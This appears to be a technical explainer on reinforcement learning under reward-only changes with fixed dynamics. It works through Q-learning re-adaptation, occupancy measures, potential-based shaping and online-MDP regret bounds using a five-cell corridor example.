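# Reinforcement learning when the reward changes and the environment does not

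## A fixed world with a changing reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, observes what follows, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Designers use the reward to define what the agent should achieve, and most of the basic theory assumes that this definition never changes.

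People change what they want, often while the world stays the same. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) describes a robot that earns 10 points for touching a certain object and is later punished for the same touch. The arm still moves as before, so the robot's knowledge of how to reach the object remains correct, but it is now wrong about whether it should. This is a reward-only change, in which the reward function changes but the states, actions and physical rules do not. Re-adaptation is the learning that follows, until the agent performs well again.

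### States, rewards and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. $P$ is called the dynamics, or transition function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step. The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now.

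A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. The values of the best possible policy satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. The bracketed quantity is the action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ once and behaves optimally afterward.

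$R$ and $P$ enter this equation separately. A new $R$ leaves $P$ untouched, but $V^*$ depends on both, and because each state's value feeds into its neighbours', one new number can alter values far away. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, start from this asymmetry. A value function or a policy belongs to one reward function, so an agent cannot simply carry it from task to task, whereas a model of the dynamics serves them all. (A policy's occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it visits each state and action, does not involve $R$ either.)

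Learning methods differ in which of these objects they store. Model-free methods learn values or a policy directly from experience and never represent the dynamics. The classic example is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, and after each step it moves one entry part of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

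Here $r$ is the reward just received, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. Only $r$ is new information about the reward, since the rest of the target comes from the agent's table.

Model-based methods estimate the dynamics and the reward function, then plan by computing a good policy from those estimates. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei et al., 2020) relates model-free and model-based methods to the neuroscience hypothesis that the brain has a habitual system, which credits actions after the fact, and a deliberative system, which considers possible futures.

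Learners also differ in where their data come from. An online learner gathers its own experience while it learns. An offline learner works from a fixed dataset recorded earlier, so it cannot check what reward a new reward function gives in places the dataset doesn't cover. Both families of methods exist in both settings.

### Switching from one task to the next

In most experiments on reward change, the agent trains in an environment under a reward function $r_1$, then under $r_2$, then $r_3$, and so on. Each reward function defines a task. In the formal version that Liu and colleagues use, all tasks share the same states, actions, dynamics and discount, and only the reward function and the distribution of starting states vary. The agent's data still changes with the task, because a new reward leads it to visit different states.

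Experimenters can announce a switch or hide it. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the usual assumption that the agent knows the boundaries between tasks and the identity of each one. If the switch is hidden, the current task becomes an unobserved part of the state, and the agent has to form beliefs about it. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes this view alongside the more common one, in which the reward function depends on time. How quickly an agent can detect a hidden switch depends on how often rewards arrive. In a simulated moon landing in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), small guiding rewards depend on the target's position, so the agent notices a new target fairly quickly. An agent that receives no reward until the end of an episode (one run from start to finish) has to wait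 until then to notice the change.

The change may also be abrupt or gradual. The same work includes an abrupt case, in which the agent picks up one of two boxes. The correct box earns the agent between 10 and 1 points, with fewer points the longer it takes, and the wrong box loses it the same amount. After 500,000, 1,000,000 and 1,500,000 steps, the signs of the rewards flip, so the correct box becomes the wrong one. Gradual change is less common in experiments. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), a hidden quantity drifts like a noisy sine wave, but it changes the dynamics rather than the reward.

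Tasks may also recur. Khetarpal and colleagues give the example of a taxi-driving agent that meets different traffic and demand in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening, every day. If it tunes its policy only to the current period, it will damage what it learned for the others, which it will need again within hours. In this example, as in most experiments, the agent's actions do not affect when the task switches. Khetarpal and colleagues call this passive non-stationarity, as opposed to active non-stationarity, where the agent's behaviour influences which task comes next.

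The obvious requirement for an agent in this position is to re-adapt quickly. Theorists measure the shortfall as regret, the reward lost relative to a stated benchmark. Experimenters often compare the agent with one that starts from scratch instead. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the common formula, which uses each agent's average score over the training period, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the two averages is divided by 1 minus the from-scratch agent's average. If the agent averages 0.7 and the from-scratch agent averages 0.5, the result is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A negative result means that the earlier training hindered the agent.

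One may also want the agent to keep its skill on old tasks, which neural networks tend to lose (catastrophic forgetting). Whether this matters depends on the use. In the setting Pan and colleagues call lifelong adaptation, only the newest task counts. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that good performance on every past task is always a fair requirement, since a person who learned tennis as a child may play badly decades later without practice. It is clearly a fair requirement for the taxi.

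The remaining demand concerns how the agent behaves between the switch and recovery. Two robots can reach the same final score even if one broke shelves on the way. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) looks for robots that adapt smoothly as well as efficiently after a sudden change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) goes further and includes safety constraints in the problem definition. These demands can conflict. An agent that erases everything it has learned at each switch loses its outdated habits, but also its old skills and any caution.

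### A corridor with two exits

A small example shows the difficulty. A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with an exit beyond each end. In each cell the agent can step left or right, and the step always succeeds. The agent receives a reward only when it exits, and the discount factor is 0.9. The left exit gives a reward of 4 in task A and 1 in task B, while the right exit gives 2 in both. These rewards come from van Seijen and colleagues, who used them in larger environments.

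From cell 3 the agent needs three steps to leave by the left exit. The reward arrives on the last of them, so the discount applies twice, and in task A the walk is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24. The walk to the right exit also takes three steps and is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. The same calculation for every cell gives these values for walking straight to one exit or the other:

| Cell | Task A, left | Task A, right | Task B, left | Task B, right |
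|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4.00** | 1.31 | 1.00 | **1.31** |
| 2 | **3.60** | 1.46 | 0.90 | **1.46** |
| 3 | **3.24** | 1.62 | 0.81 | **1.62** |
| 4 | **2.92** | 1.80 | 0.73 | **1.80** |
| 5 | **2.62** | 2.00 | 0.66 | **2.00** |

In task A, the best action is left in all five cells, even in cell 5, which is next to the other exit. In task B, it is right in all five, even in cell 1. Changing the reward for a single action in a single cell has made the old policy wrong in every cell.

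The complete reversal depends on the discount and on the size of the change. With a discount of 0.8, distance would matter more. The right exit would be best from cell 5 in both tasks and the left exit best from cell 1 in both, so the best action would change only in the three middle cells. If the left payoff fell gradually from 4 to 1, the best action would switch from left to right in cell 5 at a payoff of about 3.05, then in cell 4 at 2.47, cell 3 at 2, cell 2 at 1.62 and cell 1 at 1.31. The agent could then revise its policy one cell at a time, whereas an abrupt switch makes its old policy wrong in every cell at once.

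### Q-learning after the switch

Once a Q-learning agent has trained on task A until its table is exact, its values for stepping left match the task A column above: 4.00, 3.60, 3.24, 2.92 and 2.62. Its values for stepping right are 3.24, 2.92, 2.62, 2.36 and 2.00. Most of these are higher than the values of walking all the way to the right exit, because an action value measures the return from taking that action and then behaving optimally. In task A, after a step to the right, the agent usually does best by turning back to collect the reward of 4.

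The task then switches to B without notice. The agent starts each episode in cell 3, always takes the action with the higher value, and learns at a rate of 0.5, so that every update moves an entry halfway to its target. Its first seven updates are these:

| Episode | Cell and step | Old value | Target | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, left | 3.24 | 0.9 × 3.60 = 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 2, left | 3.60 | 0.9 × 4.00 = 3.60 | 3.60 |
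| 1 | 1, left (exit) | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3, left | 3.24 | 0.9 × 3.60 = 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 2, left | 3.60 | 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 | 3.26 |
| 2 | 1, right | 3.24 | 0.9 × 3.26 = 2.93 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 2, left | 3.26 | 0.9 × 3.09 = 2.78 | 3.02 |

The first two updates change nothing, because the outdated values they compare are consistent with each other. Only the update for the step through the exit changes a value. In the second episode the agent again walks left, since the values in cells 2 and 3 do not yet reflect the change in reward. In cell 1 it does not leave, because the value of exiting has dropped to 2.50, while the value of stepping right is still 3.24. The higher value is based on turning round and collecting a reward of 4 that no longer exists. The agent therefore steps right into cell 2, where left still has the highest value, and goes back.

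The second episode lasts 25 steps, never reaches cell 5, and ends at the left exit again, for a reward of 1. In the third, the agent takes 43 steps to reach the right exit for the first time, although that exit is only three cells from where it started. Even then, its table still has higher values for left in cells 2, 3 and 4. Each pass lowers the old values only a little, because every update uses a neighbouring value that is also too high.

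This agent gets there without deliberate exploration because its errors are all overestimates. Each action it tries turns out to be worth less than its estimate, so it moves on to the next. The opposite switch, from B to A, would require exploration. An agent trained on task B walks right, receives the 2 it predicts, and never learns that the left exit now gives 4. Adding some randomness helps only a little. If the agent picks a random direction on one step in ten, it moves left against its table on one step in twenty, and from cell 3 it will reach the left exit in about one episode out of 6,860.

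A planner that knows the corridor needs only one episode to adapt to the new reward. It walks left, receives 1, replaces the 4 in its reward estimate and solves the Bellman equation again. From the second episode on, it takes three steps to the right and collects 2. Van Seijen and colleagues measured this difference in a 25 by 4 grid, after letting each method experience the new reward only near the changed exit. The planner headed for the better exit from the first test onwards, while Q-learning needed considerable further training. The two methods differ in their ability to apply new reward information to states the agent has not visited recently, an ability that *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) treats as the classic mark of model-based learning.

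## What it means for tasks to differ only in reward

The planner in the corridor re-adapts after a single episode because everything it had learned, apart from one payoff, is still correct. This depends on the two tasks differing only in reward, and whether they do can depend on what the designer includes in the state.

### One world, many tasks

Tasks of this kind form a family of Markov decision processes. Landolfi, Thomas and Ma (2019), in *A Model-based Approach for Sample-efficient Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, write down such a family, which in the present notation has members

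$$M_i = (S, A, P, R_i, \mu, \gamma)$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions and $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. Only the reward function $R_i$ carries the number of the task. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that makes and sells goods. Its production line is fairly stable, but prices vary a lot, so the goods worth making change while the way to make them does not.

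If the dynamics are also indexed by task, rather than shared across tasks, the same action in the same state can have different consequences in different tasks. For a change to affect only the reward, the probabilities of the next states must be the same under the old task and the new one for every state and action.

### Visits and returns

A policy's return splits into a part that depends on the reward and a part that does not. The second part is the occupancy measure, the policy's discounted visits to each state and action:

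$$d_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the occupancy:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, d_\pi(s,a)$$

(Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, also multiply the occupancy by $1-\gamma$, so that its entries add up to 1.)

In the corridor, an agent that walks left from cell 3 takes three steps, whose rewards are weighted by 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Only the last step gives a reward, so in either task the return is 0.81 times the reward at the left end.

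An agent cannot produce just any pattern of visits, since it has to arrive in a state before it can act there. The Bellman flow equations express this for every state $s$:

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a')$$

The left side is the discounted number of visits to $s$. The right side adds the episodes that start in $s$ to the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. Milosevic and Scherf explain that the non-negative solutions of these equations are exactly the occupancy measures that some policy can achieve, and that they form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Because $R$ does not appear in the equations, the dynamics alone determine the polytope for a given start distribution and discount, and the reward determines only which of its points are best.

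For the corridor, the shape is a triangle. Let $x$ be the discounted weight that a policy puts on leaving by the left exit and $y$ the weight on the right exit. The agent needs at least three steps to get out from cell 3, so $x + y$ cannot exceed 0.81. The achievable pairs $(x, y)$ fill the triangle with corners at (0.81, 0) for walking left, (0, 0.81) for walking right and (0, 0) for pacing back and forth forever. A policy that chooses a direction by a fair coin toss in cell 3 and then keeps walking that way gives the midpoint of the edge between the first two corners.

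The solution to task A is the point of this triangle where $4x + 2y$ is largest, and the solution to task B is the point where $x + 2y$ is largest. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at a corner or, if there is a tie, along a whole edge. As the left payoff falls from 4, the left corner remains the best point until the payoff reaches 2, where every point on the edge between the left and right corners is equally good. Below 2, the right corner is best. If both exits had a penalty, the best policy would be to pace forever.

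### What survives a new reward

| What the agent may have stored | After a reward-only change |
|---|---|
| A model of the dynamics | As accurate as before |
| Which states it can reach, and in how many steps | Unchanged |
| The occupancy measure of any policy | Unchanged |
| Recorded steps (state, action, next state) | Valid, but their recorded rewards may be out of date |
| The value function of a policy | Generally out of date |
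| The optimal values | Generally out of date |
| The best policy | May or may not change |

The third row covers every policy, including bad ones. If a delivery robot's old route takes it past a glass door forty times a day, that route will still do so after the owner changes what counts as a good delivery. The owner can calculate the old route's value under the new rewards without sending the robot out again, by multiplying the known visits by those rewards. Successor features, covered later, build on this calculation. The owner may not know the visits for the new best route, because the robot may never have tried it.

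### The size of a change and its effect

One might expect a small change in reward to need a small change in behaviour, and a large change a large one. The corridor shows that neither holds. From cell $i$ the left exit is $i$ steps away and the right exit $6-i$ steps, so with the right exit at 2, left is the better direction as long as the left payoff is above

$$2 \times 0.9^{\,6-2i}$$

The formula gives the thresholds listed earlier, which rise from about 1.31 in cell 1 to 2 in cell 3 and 3.05 in cell 5. If the left payoff falls from 1,000 to 4, it crosses none of them, so the agent can keep acting as before. A fall from 2.01 to 1.99 crosses the threshold for cell 3 and reverses the best direction there.

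That last reversal hardly matters, though. An agent that ignores it and keeps walking left from cell 3 loses 0.81 × 0.01, or less than a hundredth of a point. Small changes can flip the best policy, but they cannot make the old one much worse, and occupancy measures give a short proof. Let $d_{old}$ be the occupancy of a policy that was best under the old reward, and $d_{new}$ that of a policy that is best under the new one. Writing $R \cdot d$ for the return, the loss from keeping the old policy is

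$$R_{new} \cdot d_{new} - R_{new} \cdot d_{old} \;\le\; (R_{new} - R_{old}) \cdot (d_{new} - d_{old}) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The first inequality holds because the old policy was at least as good as the new one under the old reward. For the second, suppose no reward changed by more than $\varepsilon$. The entries of each occupancy measure sum to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so each measure contributes at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

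Barreto and colleagues prove the same bound from the Bellman equation. They show that the best achievable value and the old policy's value can each change by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. In the worst case, the best achievable value rises while the old policy's value falls.

An agent can lose this much. Suppose it pulls one of two levers forever, both give a reward of 5, and it has settled on the left one. Then the left lever's reward drops to 4 and the right one's rises to 6. Each reward has changed by only 1, but if the agent stays with the left lever it loses 2 on every pull, which at a discount of 0.9 adds up to 20, exactly the bound. In the corridor the bound is very loose. A reward changes by 3 between tasks A and B, so the bound is 60, but the actual loss from cell 3 is 1.62 − 0.81 = 0.81, because only one reward changed and the agent can collect it only once per episode. The bound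 also grows with the discount. At 0.999 it is 2,000 times the largest change in reward.

### Many new rewards, same best policy

A new reward function can also differ from the old one at every step and still leave the best policy alone. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the best-known case in 1999. Designers often add small guiding rewards to help an agent learn, a practice called reward shaping, and they risk teaching it to collect the guiding rewards instead of doing the task. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for the discounted difference in potential on each step:

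$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the discounted sum of these extra rewards along a path, the potential of every state in between cancels, because it is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ for the starting state and $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ for the state after $T$ steps remain. If episodes never end and the potentials are bounded, the last term goes to zero as $T$ grows. Every policy's return from a given start then changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

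Suppose a designer gives the corridor's cells potentials of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 from left to right, and gives the state after either exit a potential of 0. In cell 3, a step to the right then earns 0.9 × 40 − 30 = 6, and a step to the left earns 0.9 × 20 − 30 = −12. Left is still better in task A, despite the lower reward for the first step, because the potentials lower both returns from cell 3 by 30. The return for walking to the left exit falls from 3.24 to −26.76, and the return for walking to the right exit falls from 1.62 to −28.38.

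The corridor changes compare as follows:

| Change | Rewards altered | Largest alteration | Cells with a new best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit from 1,000 to 4 | 1 | 996 | 0 |
| Left exit from 4 to 1 (task A to B) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Left exit from 2.01 to 1.99 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Both payoffs of task A doubled | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Potentials added to task A | 10 | 50 | 0 |

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that whatever remains after the cancellation at the end of an episode must not depend on the agent's actions, and that a potential of 0 in every terminal state is enough to ensure this. If the corridor's right exit had a potential of 10 instead, walking to that exit would gain 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and right would become the better direction in cell 3 even in task A.

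Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. For any shaping reward that does not have this form, there are dynamics and an original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the shaping reward added is optimal for the original reward. When the dynamics are fixed, other changes to the reward can also leave the optimal policies the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out the full set of these changes in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The set includes multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action so that the average stays the same. For example, if a step on ice leads to either of two places with equal probability, a designer can add 1 to the reward for one place and subtract 1 from the reward for the other.

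None of this guarantees that an agent in the middle of learning will keep following the best policy. Under potential-based shaping, the optimal value of every action in a state falls by $\Phi(s)$, so a table that was exact is now wrong everywhere. For example, suppose the Q-learning agent has its exact table for task A and a learning rate of 0.5 when shaping with the potentials above begins. In the first episode it steps left from cell 3, and its estimate for that step drops from 3.24 to −2.76. Its estimate for stepping right is still 2.62, so in the second episode it goes right. The best policy has not changed, but the agent has to relearn its values before it follows that policy again.

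### Hard cases for the definition

The corridor is easy to classify because its state is just the number of the cell. Richer environments are harder.

One difficulty is that the agent may not see which task it faces. In the partially observable view of Khetarpal and colleagues, the task is a hidden part of the state, so a full state of the corridor is a pair such as "cell 3, task A". The reward function over these pairs never changes, and the switch from A to B becomes part of the dynamics. The same corridor can also be described as one whose reward function changes. If the agent gives task A a probability of $p$, it expects a reward of $1 + 3p$ from the left exit, so for a single episode left is the better choice when $p$ is above one third. If many episodes remain under the same task, going left can be worthwhile at a lower probability, since the agent will know afterwards which exit to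 use. If a lamp in the corridor showed the current task, the agent would face one ordinary decision process with ten states.

The state also has to include everything the reward depends on. Barreto and colleagues tested their method in a building with four rooms and 12 objects, which the agent picks up by passing over them. Once an object is picked up, its spot gives no more reward, so the reward function would seem to keep changing to an agent that recorded only its position. The full state therefore also includes which of the objects are left, and there are $2^{12}$ = 4,096 possible combinations of them.

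The end of an episode looks like part of the task but belongs to the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one that the agent can never leave and that gives no reward. If one task ends when the robot reaches the kitchen and the next ends when it reaches the hall, then in the first task the robot can't leave the kitchen. A model learned in that task has no data on what lies beyond the kitchen, or it wrongly predicts that the robot stays there forever. A designer can avoid this by letting the robot carry on after it reaches a goal, or by keeping the rule for ending episodes separate from the model of movement.

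Endings can also make an otherwise harmless change of reward alter the best policy. In a world with no exits, adding 1 to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because it is potential-based shaping with the same potential everywhere. In the corridor, the same bonus makes it best never to leave, because pacing forever is now worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while walking from cell 3 to the left exit in task A is worth only 5.95.

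*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (Seth, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduces Banyan, a grid world that combines several of these difficulties. The agent carries objects around and joins them to make a goal object. The rules for which objects combine, and into what, are the same in all tasks. The walls differ between tasks, but the agent sees the whole grid, so one can count them as part of the state. The required recipe, however, is hidden. If the agent uses up an object it needs by making a combination that the recipe does not call for, the episode ends with a penalty of 1. The same move in the same visible situation can therefore produce a useful object in one task and end the episode in another, so from the agent's point of view the dynamics depend on the task.

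Sometimes the clash comes only from the way the designer encodes the observations. Continual World, a benchmark that Wołczyk and colleagues published in 2021, has an agent control a simulated robot arm through a sequence of ten tasks. The agent observes a list of numbers, some of which always give the position of the first object. As Liu and colleagues point out, that object is a door handle in one task and a drawer handle in another. When the arm pulls, the door handle moves along an arc and the drawer handle moves in a straight line. If the agent sees only the numbers, the same pull from the same position can have two different results, and no single model can predict both. Few people had noticed the conflict because earlier experiments used model-free methods that were given the identity of the current task and had separate outputs for each task.

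Adding the task's number to the state would remove the contradiction, but also much of the benefit of a shared world. The agent would treat the same situation under a new number as a new state, with no guarantee that what it learned under the old number still applies. Liu and colleagues changed the environment instead. In their benchmark, Continual Bench, the door, a window, a tap and the objects for three other tasks stand in a circle around the arm and stay there throughout. Switching tasks then changes only which object the arm should deal with.

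### Familiar rules in unfamiliar places

Even when two tasks share the same dynamics, an agent's model of those dynamics is only as good as its data. The planner that re-adapted in one episode had a complete map, but an agent trained only on task A may not. If it always walks left in task A, it sees cells 3, 2 and 1, while the best route in task B goes through cells 3, 4 and 5. The two routes share cell 3 but no cell-action pair, so the agent may have no record of any step it needs for task B.

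In the corridor, an agent could reasonably guess that a step right from cell 4 works like a step right from cell 1. Neural networks generalize in this way, but their predictions are less reliable the further the new states are from the training data. The agent then plans with predictions it has never checked, and the new reward may lead it to the places where they are wrong. If training continues, a network that learns only from recent steps may also lose accuracy in the places the agent used to visit.

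How much this matters in practice depends on how different the tasks are and how widely the agent has explored. Landolfi and colleagues trained models on simulated robots that had to run at different speeds or in different directions. They found that a model learned on one task could transfer well to the others, often without any new data. It did especially well when the robot could also collect a small number of steps under the new reward, because those steps come from the states that matter for the new task, where the old data are most likely to be sparse.

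## How costly a reward change must be

After the reward switched in the corridor, the planner adapted in one episode and Q-learning took longer. A better method can narrow that gap, but some loss is unavoidable because no agent can respond to a new reward before seeing any sign of it. Theorists have worked out how small the loss can be. Fixed dynamics help a great deal, though how much depends on the benchmark.

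### Two benchmarks

Static regret compares the agent's total reward with that of the single policy that would have earned the most from start to finish. Dynamic regret compares it with that of the best sequence of policies, where the policy can change whenever the reward does.

Suppose the corridor alternates between task A and task B every 100 episodes, for 1,000 episodes, and every episode starts in cell 3. Walking left is worth 3.24 per episode in task A and 0.81 in task B, for a total of 2,025. Walking right is worth 1.62 per episode in both tasks, for a total of 1,620. The best single policy is to walk left throughout. The best sequence of policies is to walk left in task A and right in task B, for a total of 2,430. An agent that always walks left has a static regret of zero even though it never adapts to the change of task, and its dynamic regret is 405.

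Static regret is still useful when rewards change erratically. If rewards can change in any way at every step, an agent can still match the best single policy, but it can't match the best sequence of policies because it would have to predict each change.

### Learning against an adversary

In *Online Markov Decision Processes*, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2009) let an adversary choose a new reward function at every step, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent knows the dynamics, which never change. After each step it sees the whole reward function for that step, including the rewards in states it did not visit, which is called full information. One of their examples is a shop manager who knows the pattern of demand but faces prices and storage costs that vary from period to period.

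Their method builds on an older problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among $N$ experts, sees how well each did, and gives more weight to the successful ones. After $T$ rounds its regret against the best expert is of order $\sqrt{T \log N}$, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Treating every policy as an expert would be impractical, because even 50 states and 4 actions give $4^{50}$ policies, about $10^{30}$. Even-Dar and colleagues instead put a small expert algorithm in each state, with the available actions as its experts. After each step the agent computes the action values of its current policy under the reward function it has just seen, and in every state it shifts weight towards the actions with high values.

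These local adjustments add up to a good policy because of an identity. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, the difference in average reward is

$$\rho(\pi') - \rho(\pi) = \sum_s d_{\pi'}(s)\,\big[\,Q_\pi(s,\pi') - Q_\pi(s,\pi)\,\big]$$

where $d_{\pi'}(s)$ is the share of time that $\pi'$ spends in state $s$ in the long run. With fixed dynamics, these shares are the same at every step. The regret against $\pi'$ is then a weighted average of the regrets in the individual states, and the expert algorithms keep each of those small. If the dynamics changed, the weights would change too, and the agent could do well in a state on average but badly at the times when that state mattered.

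The resulting bound on the average loss per step is

$$4\tau^2\sqrt{\frac{\log |A|}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{3\tau\log |A|}{T}} + \frac{4\tau}{T}$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\tau$ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the agent's starting state no longer matters. The number of states does not appear in the bound. With a mixing time of 5 and four actions, the bound is about 0.12 per step after a million steps and 0.012 after a hundred million.

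### One update in full

A later family of methods adjusts the whole occupancy measure at once. Zimin and Neu, in *Online Learning in Episodic Markovian Decision Processes by Relative Entropy Policy Search*, consider episodes of $L$ steps without discounting, so that the occupancy $q(s,a)$ is simply the probability that the agent passes through state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. After episode $t$, with reward function $r_t$, the agent moves to

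$$q_{t+1} = \arg\max_{q \in \Delta}\ \Big\{ \eta \sum_{s,a} q(s,a)\, r_t(s,a) - D(q \,\|\, q_t) \Big\}$$

(Zimin and Neu write this with losses instead of rewards.) Here $\Delta$ is the polytope of achievable occupancy measures, $\eta$ is a learning rate, and $D$ is the relative entropy, which measures how far $q$ has moved from $q_t$. The update favors a higher return under the latest reward but penalizes moving far from $q_t$. This is a form of mirror descent, a general method for optimizing step by step within a fixed set.

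Suppose the agent in the corridor chooses a direction in cell 3 and then has to keep walking until it exits. After some time in task A it goes left with probability 0.9. The task switches to B, and at the end of the episode the agent sees that the left exit now gives 1 and the right exit 2. With $\eta = 0.5$, the update has two parts:

1. The agent multiplies each entry of $q$ by $e^{\eta r}$. The two steps before each exit have no reward, so their entries stay at 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right. The entry for the left exit becomes $0.9 \times e^{0.5} = 1.48$, and the entry for the right exit becomes $0.1 \times e^{1} = 0.27$.
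2. No policy can produce these numbers, because the agent can't leave by an exit more often than it walks towards it. The agent therefore picks the closest achievable occupancy measure, as measured by $D$. In this example that means taking the geometric mean of the three entries on each path, 1.063 and 0.140, and rescaling them to add up to 1.

The new probability of going left is 0.884. Zimin and Neu prove that with full information and losses between 0 and 1 per step, the static regret after $T$ episodes is at most $2L\sqrt{T\log(|S||A|/L)}$. They also cover bandit feedback, in which the agent sees only the losses on its own path. The agent then divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, so a loss it had a one in ten chance of seeing is multiplied by ten. The bound rises to $2\sqrt{L|S||A|T\log(|S||A|/L)}$, and no algorithm can do much better in either case.

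The agent does not need to know the dynamics in advance, as long as they are fixed. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) cites a regret bound of order $L|S|\sqrt{|A|T}$ for an agent that has to learn them as it goes. For environments without episodes, *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2019) reduces the dependence on the mixing time from $\tau^2$ to $\sqrt{\tau}$, but adds a factor that grows very slowly with the number of states. Its version for very large state spaces builds occupancy measures from a small number of features. The computation required depends on the number of features, but the method competes only with policies that those features can represent.

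All these guarantees concern static regret, and an agent with low static regret can be slow to adapt. In the corridor, each episode of task A multiplies the odds of going left by $e^{1/3}$, and each episode of task B multiplies them by $e^{-1/6}$. If the agent starts with even odds and spends 100 episodes in task A, it needs 200 episodes of task B before it is as likely to go right as left. This number does not depend on $\eta$. By then, always walking left and always walking right would have earned the same total, $100 \times 4 + 200 \times 1 = 300 \times 2 = 600$, so the agent starts to favor right exactly when right becomes the best single policy in hindsight. For most of those 200 episodes it earns nearly 1 less per episode than it would by walking right, yet its static regret stays small.

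### If the dynamics can change too

All of these methods need each policy to have the same occupancy measure in every episode. If an adversary also picks the dynamics, the same policy may reach a state often in one episode and hardly ever in the next, so the polytope of occupancy measures keeps changing (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*).

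Jin and colleagues write that adversarial dynamics make no-regret learning impossible. But *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ under such dynamics. Both claims are correct because they rest on different assumptions.

The positive result assumes that the agent has full information about the rewards and dynamics after each step, and that every policy mixes quickly under any dynamics the adversary picks. The agent's regret against a chosen set of policies $\Pi$ is then at most $(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\log|\Pi|} + \log|\Pi|$. The algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in $\Pi$. If $\Pi$ contains all deterministic policies for 50 states and 4 actions, $\log|\Pi|$ is only about 69, so the bound is reasonable, but the agent would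 have to update about $10^{30}$ weights.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also show that this computing problem is probably unavoidable in general. They consider an agent that has to find short routes while an adversary changes the map and the cost of each road. An efficient algorithm with low regret would solve learning parity with noise, a problem cryptographers use because they believe it is hard. These maps are deterministic, so they don't meet the mixing condition of the positive result. Efficient algorithms exist when the adversary controls only the map or only the costs and the other is random.

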